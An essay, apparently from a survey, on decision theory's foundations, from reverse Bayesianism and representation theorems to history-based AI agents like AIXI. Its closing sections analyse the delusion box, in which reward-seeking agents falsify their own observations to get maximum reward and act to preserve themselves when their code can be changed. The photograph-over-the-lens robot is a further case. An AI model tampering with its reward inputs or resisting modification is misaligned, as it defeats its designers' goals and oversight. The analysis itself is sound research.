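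Karni and Vierø's axioms connect preferences before and after a discovery, and their main result is a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. New possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose the couple give a candidate a 0.6 probability of being good and a 0.4 probability of being careless, then realize that she might leave without notice. If they give this a probability of 0.1, the others become 0.54 and 0.36, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The rule does not determine the 0.1. It is also doubtful when the discovery comes with evidence. If the couple first think of nannies leaving because a former employer complains that this one did, they may well conclude that she is also more likely to be careless. One can treat the discovery and the complaint as separate steps and apply the rule only to the discovery, but the couple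 learned both at once.

### Choosing between descriptions

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, extend Blume and colleagues' approach from tests to the choices themselves. Their simple acts have the form do(φ), meaning "make the sentence φ true". A policymaker might compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing. The first act leaves open whether businesses close or employers replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern borrow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's treatment of sentences such as "if the wage were $15, …", so that from each state, the act leads to the closest state in which φ is true.

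Bjorndahl and Halpern construct the states, the probabilities, the utilities and the measure of closeness using only the policymaker's preferences among such acts and their conditional versions. If the preferences obey their axioms, she chooses as if she first filled in the details of each act and then maximized expected utility. Two policymakers can therefore disagree about do(the minimum wage is $15) because they fill in different side effects, even if they value those effects alike. However, there is always exactly one closest state, so a policymaker who is unsure whether businesses would close has to express this as uncertainty about the present, such as how much profit they are making now.

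Evan Piermont and Marcus Pivato assume even less about the agent's language. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) starts with a set of descriptions that can be joined by "and" or "or", together with a complete and transitive ranking of them. The set need not contain negations, since it may be sensible to talk about all apples but not about all non-apples. One axiom requires a more specific description to be at least as good as a less specific one. The other requires that if two descriptions are each better than a third, joining them with "or" gives a description that is also better than the third.

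Piermont and Pivato use these axioms to derive a set of outcomes, a ranking of them, and a rule for choosing. The agent uses no probabilities and judges each description by the worst outcome that fits it. She therefore ranks "Lisbon or Oslo" equal to Oslo, the worse of the two, whereas Jeffrey's diplomat ranked it strictly between them. The derived outcomes can be more detailed than any description she has, and a further axiom makes the smallest suitable set of them unique.

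They have in mind people such as a negotiator reading a contract, who expects the other side to exploit every vague clause. For her, added detail can only remove bad readings. The axiom is much less plausible in a shop, where it forbids a customer to prefer "an apple" to "a bruised apple" because the first might also turn out to be bruised. If she expected a friend to pick the apple, she could reverse the axioms and judge each description by its best outcome. Most customers expect neither the worst apple nor the best, and representing what they do expect requires something like the probabilities that these axioms leave out.

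## Whether utility is a basic quantity or a summary of preferences

Ramsey, Savage, Bolker, and Blume and colleagues all start with a person's preferences and derive a utility function from them. Their proofs don't establish what the numbers measure. When the woman with the umbrella gives 7 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, the 7 could be the strength of a desire that leads her to act as she does, or simply a record of what she would choose. It could also measure how good the outcome is for her, which she might be wrong about.

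Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, which social scientists may postulate just as physicists postulate electrons. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses "realist" for someone who thinks that degrees of belief exist independently of preferences and help cause them, and the word also suits someone who thinks the same of utility. A constructivist takes preferences as basic and treats probability and utility as a way of describing their pattern. The philosopher Patrick Maher took this view in 1993, when he called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

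Samir Okasha, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), thinks that realism is better for describing behaviour, but that a theory of how people ought to choose needs the constructivist reading. One reason to agree is that a realist who tells people to maximize expected utility has to explain why they should average their utilities instead of, for example, giving extra weight to the worst case. A constructivist asks only that their preferences be consistent, and can prove that the averaging follows.

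In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome applies the axioms to the relation "better than", which may differ from anyone's preferences. A smoker's preferences, for example, may give smoking a high utility even though smoking is bad for him. If betterness satisfies the axioms, a utility function represents which prospects are better, but showing that its numbers measure how much better they are requires a further argument.

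### What a representation theorem proves

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a representation theorem shows only that a person whose preferences satisfy its axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. That doesn't make the description true, just as a bank machine isn't a human teller even though one can describe it as a teller who never tires.

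In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but he still chooses whatever will keep her safe. A representation theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, so it assigns him the same ones as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. A constructivist will object that nobody's desires could conflict with his preferences in this way, but that requires an assumption beyond the theorem.

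If the assumption that people maximize expected utility is a claim about psychology, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One could always invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by supposing that people especially love a bargain on groceries, but a utility function that includes every habit and impulse is only what remains of preference after belief is taken out. The claim that people roughly maximize expected utility is more cautious, but rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, fit the experiments better. And if the claim is only about people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, nobody has found any such people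 to test it on.

The constructivist can avoid all this by defining a person's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. But then the many people who break the axioms have no utilities, and, as Easwaran noted, people who obey the axioms get no advice from the formula.

The theorem has a similar gap when theorists use it to justify a norm. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for rarely distinguishing between justifying claims about rational belief and desire and measuring those attitudes. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones pours the whisky in front of him down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. As long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan, he satisfies every axiom, so the axioms alone cannot show that he did anything wrong.

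David Christensen tried to close this gap with a norm connecting belief to preference. If a person is more confident of B than of A, she ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm constrains only the order of her degrees of belief. Replacing every probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 keeps the order, but gives "the fair coin lands heads" a degree of 0 and a contradiction a degree of −1.

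A constructivist could claim only that people ought to choose as if they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this merely repeats the axioms, so the theorem is no longer needed. That seems too hasty, because even if the axioms determine which of two unfamiliar gambles a woman should prefer, she needs the numbers to work out which one it is, as she did with the apple and the banana.

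### The same choices on another scale

Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. One such scale replaces each probability P with b = 9P + 1, so it runs from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a certainty. In the umbrella example, rain goes from 0.2 to 2.8 and no rain from 0.8 to 8.2. The two degrees add up to 11, although "it rains or it doesn't" has a degree of 10.

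To recover the woman's choices, one changes the rule for combining belief with utility. For each state, multiply the utility of the outcome by b and then subtract the utility once:

V(A) = [b(S₁) × U(O₁) − U(O₁)] + … + [b(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ) − U(Oₙ)].

Since b = 9P + 1, b × U − U equals 9P × U, so the total is always nine times the expected utility. Leaving the umbrella scores (2.8 × 0 − 0) + (8.2 × 10 − 10) = 72, and taking it scores (2.8 × 7 − 7) + (8.2 × 7 − 7) = 63. These are nine times the original scores of 8 and 7, and the ranking of all acts stays the same. Savage's theorem therefore yields a unique probability function only for someone who has already decided to multiply probabilities by utilities and add the results.

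The same trick works on utility. We can replace each utility u with 2ᵘ, which turns 0, 7 and 10 into 1, 128 and 1,024. Instead of averaging, we then raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. Leaving the umbrella now scores 1^0.2 × 1,024^0.8 = 256, and taking it scores 128, so she still leaves it. But the gap between the worst and middle outcomes, which was more than twice the gap between the middle and best, is now about a seventh of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes the ratios of such gaps only if we combine utilities by ordinary averaging.

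Zynda suggested that only what all the successful scales share can be real. Since b and P have little in common except the order in which they put propositions, he concluded that degrees of belief are purely a matter of order. Meacham and Weisberg object that this view leaves out too much. It allows a woman to think rain more likely than snow, but not much more likely, and it doesn't allow anyone else to be more confident of rain than she is. They argue that hardly anyone would need to think about whether to bet on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but that choosing between bets on Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take longer. The obvious explanation is that the first two beliefs differ much more in strength than the second two, which an ordering can't express.

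Alan Hájek replied to Zynda that b is not a probability function because it breaks the axioms of probability. But the question is whether b can represent the same beliefs as P, and P is itself only a representation of them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that limiting degrees of belief to the range from 0 to 1 is a convention, since it is hard to say what would be wrong with believing something to degree 7 until someone explains what that means.

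*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the best realist reply, which compares belief with length. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is F = k × x, where x is the stretch in metres and k is the spring's stiffness. Suppose a physicist records every stretch as m = 9x + 1. An unstretched spring then has m = 1, so using m in place of x in the old formula would wrongly give it a force. If she rewrites the law as F = k × (m − 1) / 9, her predictions are correct again. She has expressed the same lengths and the same law in different notation, so nobody would conclude that only the order of lengths is real. Zynda did the same with belief and the expected-utility rule.

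A realist must still say which alternatives differ in more than notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* roughly treats an alternative as a mere change of notation if the numbers for belief and the numbers for utility can be translated separately, with a single rule for each, while keeping every preference. Zynda's scale passes this test because 0.3 always becomes 3.7, whatever the proposition and whatever the person wants. The scale of powers of 2 also passes.

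Other alternatives fail because no single rule translates the old utilities or probabilities into the new ones. As Savage's critics noticed, if two states are equally likely, one can change their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and keep all of a person's preferences by adjusting the utilities. An outcome that was worth 10 in both states is then worth 6.25 in the first and 25 in the second. The alternative probabilities in Jeffrey's theory also fail, because they depend on desirability as well as on the old probability. A difference in attitude to risk can also cancel out a difference in belief. Suppose one woman's degrees of belief are probabilities and she maximizes expected utility. Another woman's degree of belief in anything is the square root of the first woman's, but she is so cautious that she squares her confidence of reaching each level of utility before using it as a weight. They make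 the same choices, although on the usual reading of these theories only the first is neutral about risk.

This is a convincing answer to Zynda, but it leaves the realist with a harder problem. We cannot tell from Mr. Smith's bets whether he is confident that his wife will survive or would care less about money if she died. If beliefs are real, these are different states of mind, so a realist needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what Mr. Smith says or how frightened he is. Meacham and Weisberg would welcome this, since they think that belief and desire are tied to emotion, perception and memory as well as to choice, and that psychological research will be needed to say exactly what they are.

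### Expected utility without a representation theorem

Easwaran starts, as a realist would like to, from probabilities and facts about which outcomes a person values more, and derives the preferences she ought to have. A familiar argument for preferring what maximizes expected utility is that doing so almost certainly goes well over a long series of choices. Easwaran rejects this argument because any finite series might still go badly, and to decide whether that small chance matters, she would already need a rule for weighing probability against value.

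His own theory starts with dominance: if one act has a strictly better outcome than another in every state, an agent ought to prefer it. This rule is hard to deny, but it settles few choices. For example, it doesn't rank an act that pays $10 if a Democrat becomes president and $30 otherwise against one that pays $20 either way.

Easwaran next pairs the states of different acts. An agent should be indifferent between two acts if their states can be paired so that paired states have the same outcome and paired sets of states have the same probability. For example, it makes no difference whether a prize depends on a fair coin landing heads or a fair die showing an odd number. Together with dominance, this principle yields what economists call stochastic dominance. Roughly, one act is better than another if it is more likely to reach any given level of value. Easwaran proves this for acts whose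 possible outcomes each have a positive probability, if the states are rich enough to pair in this way, and conjectures that it holds more generally.

Pairing states also lets an agent rank some gambles that expected utility cannot. A St. Petersburg game that pays in units of utility has infinite expected utility, and so does the Leningrad game, which pays one unit more at every possible length. Expected utility therefore cannot rank them, but dominance favours the Leningrad game. Even if the two games use different coins and one of them ends on tails, the agent can prefer the Leningrad game by pairing heads with tails.

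The last principle is about trade-offs. If one act is better than another by some amount in one set of states, worse by the same amount in an equally probable set, and equally good everywhere else, an agent ought to be indifferent between the two acts. Together with dominance, this principle implies every preference that expected utility theory requires between acts with finite expected utilities.

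The umbrella example shows how. Leaving the umbrella has a utility of 0 if it rains, with probability 0.2, and 10 if it doesn't. Use a spinner to divide "no rain" into four equally likely parts, so that there are five states with a probability of 0.2 each. The act's utilities are

0, 10, 10, 10, 10.

Moving 2 units from the first 10 to the 0 gives 2, 8, 10, 10, 10, and by the trade-off principle this is exactly as good. Repeating the move with each of the other 10s gives

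8, 8, 8, 8, 8.

Taking the umbrella has a utility of 7 in all five states, so leaving it is better by dominance. She has reached the standard answer without calculating an average.

Easwaran proves that the principles never conflict if probabilities and outcomes meet certain conditions, whereas a representation theorem assumes consistent preferences from the start. But he has to leave out the rule that an act is better if it is better in some states and never worse. Suppose a dart will land on a random point of a circle, and an act has value n at the point n radians clockwise from a fixed starting point, for every whole number n, whether positive, negative or zero. These points are all different, because no whole number of full turns is a whole number of radians. The act has value 0 everywhere else. Turning this pattern one radian anticlockwise raises the value at each of these points by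 1 and changes nothing elsewhere, so the rule says the new act is better. The pairing principle requires indifference, because the probabilities of the values are unchanged. Easwaran keeps the pairing principle. The conflict cannot arise when there are finitely many states.

Treating utility as basic has several advantages over deriving it from preference. A woman whose preferences don't match her utilities has made a mistake, so the expected-utility formula gives her real advice. She need not have preferences among Savage's impossible acts, because Easwaran requires only that there be facts about what she ought to prefer if she considered them. It is not obvious, though, that there are such facts about being paid and dead while alive. She may also find some outcomes incomparable, such as careers in the army and the priesthood.

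The theory also doesn't have to derive probability from preference. Easwaran relies on Joyce's 1998 argument that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some other degrees of belief that obey those laws are closer to the truth whatever happens. That argument uses only dominance, so Easwaran can take probabilities as given without arguing in a circle. A theorist who disagrees with one of his principles can also replace it and keep the rest. This helps people who think the choices in Allais's example are rational, because they will probably want to change the trade-off principle.

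Easwaran's argument depends mostly on the principle that equal gains and losses in equally likely states balance. Whether that is plausible depends on what a difference in utility is. If choices among gambles define these differences, as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern, equal differences balance by definition. But Easwaran wants the differences to exist before any preferences among gambles. If they are differences in how intensely a person desires things, she may reasonably refuse to give up 2 units in a good state for 2 more in an equally likely bad one, or insist on doing so, because she also cares how the good and bad outcomes are spread. Easwaran leaves open what determines the differences, and admits that answering this might eventually lead back to representation theorems.

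### Pain in cold water

Felt pleasure and pain are obvious candidates for values that exist before choice. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier tested how closely choice follows them. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The order of the trials varied between students. They then chose which trial to repeat.

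Of the 32 participants, 22 (69 per cent) chose the long trial, as did about 80 per cent of those whose pain had eased towards the end. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, so the short one is better by Edgeworth's area under the curve. Kahneman and his colleagues explained the result by saying that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain was 8 at 14 °C and averaged 7 over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, ending at 6. The total pain is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 7 × 30 = 690 for the long one. But the average of the worst moment and the last is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long one seems less bad in memory.

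In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad it feels. They proposed measuring experienced utility directly, by asking people to rate their feelings from moment to moment and adding up the ratings over time, much as Edgeworth had imagined. Economists could use the totals to check whether people choose what will feel best.

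The experiment is good evidence that experienced utility and decision utility are different quantities. It also casts doubt on inferring from a person's choices how much pleasure or pain the outcomes will bring. But it does not show that the students violated expected utility theory. Someone who prefers the long trial can have complete and transitive preferences and satisfy every other axiom, because the axioms don't require him to prefer less pain.

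Whether the students chose badly depends on what they cared about. A student who wanted as little pain as possible, but whose memory misled him about the long trial, was mistaken about the facts. His utilities can still be sensible, and the usual advice to maximize expected utility still applies once he has better information. A student who wanted a less unpleasant memory may have chosen well. The claim that he should care only about the pain itself requires a theory of what is good for people, such as Bentham's, and the experiment does not provide one.

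Moment-to-moment ratings can show which of two feelings is worse, but not by how much. A student who rates one pain 8 and another 4 has not said that the first is twice as bad. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin therefore also need judgments about how intensity trades off against duration. If one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, the first pain should count three times as much per minute. These judgments require ranking whole episodes, so this method also derives its numbers from a ranking, but it ranks experiences by how good or bad they are, not by what anyone would choose.

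## Artificial agents defined by what they observe, 2000–2026

People who use Savage's or Jeffrey's theory already know about eggs, weather and insurance, but the designer of an artificial agent can't assume the machine does, and has to decide what it will receive as input. A robot gets camera images and sensor readings, but nobody can give it the state of the world. One branch of computer science therefore describes an agent only by the signals it exchanges with its environment.

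At each step t, the agent performs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ. The percept consists of an observation oₜ and usually a reward rₜ, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. The sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ is the agent's history, and a policy is a rule that picks an action after every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions, and it need not mention any objects. Two worlds that give the same probabilities count as the same environment, even if they differ internally.

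### AIXI

Decision theory tells an agent what to do if it knows how likely each environment is, but a robot in unfamiliar surroundings does not know this. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), filled the gap with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The resulting agent, AIXI, treats every computer program that turns actions into percepts as a hypothesis about its environment. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of some percepts, given the actions, is

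ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that output e₁…eₜ when they receive a₁…aₜ.

If the interaction lasts m steps, AIXI's action at step k is the aₖ with the highest value of

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an artificial agent defined by its actions and percepts. At step k, it chooses the action aₖ that maximizes Σ over eₖ, max over aₖ₊₁, Σ over eₖ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ). Here eᵢ is the percept that follows action aᵢ, rᵢ is the reward contained in that percept, and m is the last step the agent considers. The term ξ weights each sequence of percepts by its probability given the actions, using a mixture of computable environments. The formula sums over percepts and has no variable for states of the world.

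Each sum averages over percepts that the agent can't control, and each maximum is a choice it will make after seeing the earlier percepts.

A hypothetical robot has a green button, a red button and two presses left. Only two programs fit its history so far. In the first, which is 3 bits long, green always gives a reward of 1 and red gives nothing. In the second, which is 5 bits long, red gives 1 and green gives nothing. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot presses green first, it has a 0.8 chance of getting 2 in total and a 0.2 chance of getting nothing, then switching to red and getting 1. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If it presses red first, its expected reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The robot therefore presses green, and if green gives nothing, it rules out the shorter program and switches to red.

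AIXI does the same with every program. Hutter's later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), argues that AIXI could learn any learnable task, but describes it as more a definition than an algorithm. AIXI is only limit-computable, which roughly means that a real program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's answer, but with no way to tell when it has settled.

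AIXI assumes very little, but it does assume a programming language. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a language with a short word for "red" could reverse the robot's weights. The robot's first press therefore depends on the language somebody chose for it, although evidence will eventually correct its beliefs about its buttons.

### Histories in place of states

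Most research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, starts from states instead. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The agent sees the current state s. Together with its action a, this determines the probabilities of the next state s′, and nothing earlier matters. A backgammon position is a state in this sense, because how the players reached it makes no difference to what can happen next. The value of a state under the best policy is

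V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. For a history-based agent, the corresponding formula is

V(h) = max over a of Σ over e of P(e | h, a) × [r + γ × V(hae)],

where hae is the history h followed by the action a and the percept e.

The formulas have nearly the same form, but a backgammon player can reach the same position again and try another move, whereas an agent never has the same history twice because its history only gets longer.

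In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) say they think histories are a better foundation than states for agents that never stop learning. A typical Markov decision process has a best policy, and an agent that has found it can stop learning. Researchers also tend to assume that an agent can restart its task or get back to any state it has left. Outside games and simulations it usually can't. For example, a person who has read a sentence can't return to the state of not having read it. Bowling and Elelimy add that the world is far too complicated for any agent to represent, so an agent will keep being surprised even if the world's laws are fixed.

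One proposal starts from a "history process", in which the environment is any function from a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation. The agent's goal is a preference relation over histories. Bowling and others proved a representation theorem in 2023 showing that preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be expressed as a discounted sum of rewards R(a, o), one for each action and observation. The agent still has "states", but these are its own summaries of its history.

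Without a best policy to aim for, they need another standard of success, and they use hindsight rationality. Consider a music service that chooses every day between jazz and rock. For the alternative "always play jazz", one asks on each day how much more reward the service could have expected by playing jazz from that day on. The regret for this alternative is the average of these differences over all the days so far:

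regret = (1/T) × Σ over t of [expected return from hₜ under the alternative − expected return from hₜ under the agent's own rule].

An agent is hindsight rational if its regret approaches zero for every alternative on a chosen list. An agent that sometimes chooses at random can estimate this regret from its own experience.

The comparison always starts from the situation the agent is actually in, so an agent can score well even after a serious mistake. Suppose the service plays something so unpleasant on the first day that the listener cancels his subscription. From then on no music earns anything, so each further day adds no regret and average regret falls toward zero. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure can't generally rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well to the situations it meets.

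A defender of Markov decision processes can also correctly reply that any process fits the model if the whole history counts as the state. But then no state would recur, and most methods for finding a best policy rely on states recurring.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, apply the proposal to commercial systems. The ride-hailing company Lyft uses an agent to match drivers with passengers, and every match moves a driver, which changes the matches available later. An agent that kept learning after its launch brought in over $30 million more a year. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, retrains on their reactions about every two hours. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions after this training, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Both results support learning after launch, but neither shows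 that theorists should start from histories, since one could describe the positions of Lyft's drivers as states. The formula that Behdin and colleagues give for Cursor's training is also written in terms of states.

### The experience machine

The main objection to starting from observations is that they can be faked. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic example in 1974. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You can choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you will not know you are there. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

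Most people do refuse to enter the experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students chose reality. But the philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refused only because they were attached to the life they already had. In 2010 he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and being offered the chance to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent would stay even if they were really millionaires in Monaco.

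Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an unjustified preference for things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers illustrates it with students who received a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent swapped when given the chance, although random assignment should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that this bias, together with a dislike of risk, may explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine.

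Researchers later tried to remove the bias by asking survey participants about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the changes.

| Question | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 84% |
| Already in a machine; real life is in prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Already in a machine; real life is unlike life so far (De Brigard) | 41% |
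| Already in a machine; real life is as a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, who enjoys life far more in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
| Boris, who is equally happy in either (Rowland) | 90% |

De Brigard's figures are less decisive than they look, partly because only 24 people answered the question about prison. Leaving the machine also meant giving up every friend they thought they had, which is a reason to stay that has nothing to do with bias. Rowland's result suggests that many people want both pleasure and reality, and will trade one for the other. However, the survey had no option for saying that the two lives are equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. Even so, someone who is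 95 per cent sure that only happiness matters should still choose reality for Boris, because Boris loses nothing by it and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is better.

These surveys bear on whether contact with reality is good for people. For decision theory, it is enough that a person can rationally want it. A woman who has thought carefully about status quo bias and still refuses the experience machine doesn't violate any of Savage's or Jeffrey's axioms. A theory that gives utility only to the experiences she has after she chooses can't represent her preference, because those experiences would be better inside the machine.

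A theory of histories can represent a preference against plugging into an experience machine, because an agent's history includes her actions as well as her experiences. She can assign different utilities to a history in which she plugs in and then has the experience of having written a triumphant novel, and one in which she writes for years and then has the same experience. The machine makes her forget that she plugged in, but she chooses beforehand, so she doesn't need to remember it afterwards.

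### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) adds a similar machine to the theory of history-based agents. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but part of each action is a program for the box to run, so the agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau ask what agents with different utility functions would do after discovering the box. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are not fully proved. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward.

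A reinforcement-learning agent, such as AIXI, gets its utility from the reward in its observations. If a box lets it control those observations, it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least p per step, and not trying it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box if p is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, any probability above two-thirds is enough.

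A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step it takes. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal but the box can produce the right observations in three, it will use the box even if it thinks the probability that the box exists is only a little above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, will make the box show something monotonous.

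The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Observations it writes itself rule out very little, so it has to look at the outside world to learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best model for a general artificial intelligence. It is hard to fool, but its designers can't use it to look after anything, because its goal doesn't depend on how the world turns out.

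In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that already gets the maximum reward from the box cannot gain more, but it will lose the reward if something alters its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, at least in a simple case, the best such agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box replaces the observations that would warn them of danger.

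All three agents that use the box have utility functions that ignore part of the history. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends on its observations but not its actions, so programming the box to show the goal counts as reaching it. Ring and Orseau's general definition allows a utility function to depend on both observations and actions.

### The diamond and the photograph

In a simple example, a robot looks after a diamond that it can see only through a camera. A safe diamond is worth 1 unit of utility. If the robot does nothing, the diamond will be safe with probability 0.2. Guarding it raises the probability to 0.9 but subtracts 0.1 units of utility. The robot can also paste a photograph of the diamond over the lens, which subtracts nothing and leaves the probability at 0.2.

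If utility depends on the final image and the cost of guarding, the photograph is worth 1.0 because the camera is certain to show a diamond, while guarding is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If utility depends on the diamond instead of the image, guarding is still worth 0.8 but the photograph is worth only 0.2. The robot seems to need utilities for things in the world to make the right choice.

In fact, it can make the right choice with utilities for histories alone. Let U(w) be the utility of a world w, and give each history the average utility of the worlds it might belong to:

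u(h) = E[U(world) | h] = Σ over w of P(w | h) × U(w).

| Action | Final image | Probability | u(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guard | Empty case | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Paste photograph | Diamond | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | Diamond | 0.2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | Empty case | 0.8 | 0 |

As before, guarding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8, and pasting up the photograph has 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. An image of a diamond is worth 0.2 after the agent pastes up a photograph and 1 after it does nothing, because the image is evidence of a real diamond only in the second case.

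The general result takes one line. The expected utility of a policy π is

Σ over h of P(h | π) × u(h) = Σ over h of P(h | π) × Σ over w of P(w | h) × U(w) = Σ over w of P(w | π) × U(w).

The last step sums each world's probability over all the histories that could occur in it. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility whether one calculates it from histories or from worlds.

It also works when someone other than the robot produces the false image. Suppose that a thief who gets past the robot leaves a photograph half the time. After guarding, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.95, and when it does, the diamond is there with probability 0.9/0.95. This history has a utility of 0.9/0.95 − 0.1, or about 0.85, and the history in which the camera shows an empty case still has a utility of −0.1. The expected utility of guarding is again 0.8.

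The same approach applies to a friend's secret betrayal. A loyal friend and a perfect deceiver produce the same history h, so they get the same u(h), but u(h) is lower the more likely deception is. Someone who cares about real loyalty will therefore avoid actions that make a secret betrayal more likely, even if she would never find out.

In Jeffrey's terms, u(h) is the desirability of the proposition that h happens. Desirability depends on beliefs as well as values, so the result requires a fixed prior, meaning that u(h) uses the probabilities the agent starts with. The agent can still learn from experience, because experience is part of h. But suppose someone copies the table above into another robot, which starts out believing that an unguarded diamond is safe with probability 0.95 and a guarded one with probability 0.97. Between guarding and the photograph, this robot should choose the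 photograph, which is worth 0.95, against 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87 for guarding. The copied table still gives the photograph 0.2, so the robot will guard.

The other condition is that the agent influences the world only through its actions. This fails if, for example, a robot guarding a diamond has an alarm but no camera, and a thief can read its program. The thief leaves the diamond alone if the robot is programmed to guard it when the alarm sounds, but steals it without setting off the alarm if the robot is programmed never to guard it. The robot's history is the same in both cases, since the alarm stays silent and the robot does nothing, so no single number u(h) is right for both. In the derivation, P(w | h) would have to depend on the policy as well as the history.

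The agent also needs a reliable record of its history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. If something deletes the record of pasting up the photograph, the robot will see what looks like a diamond and give its history a utility of 1.

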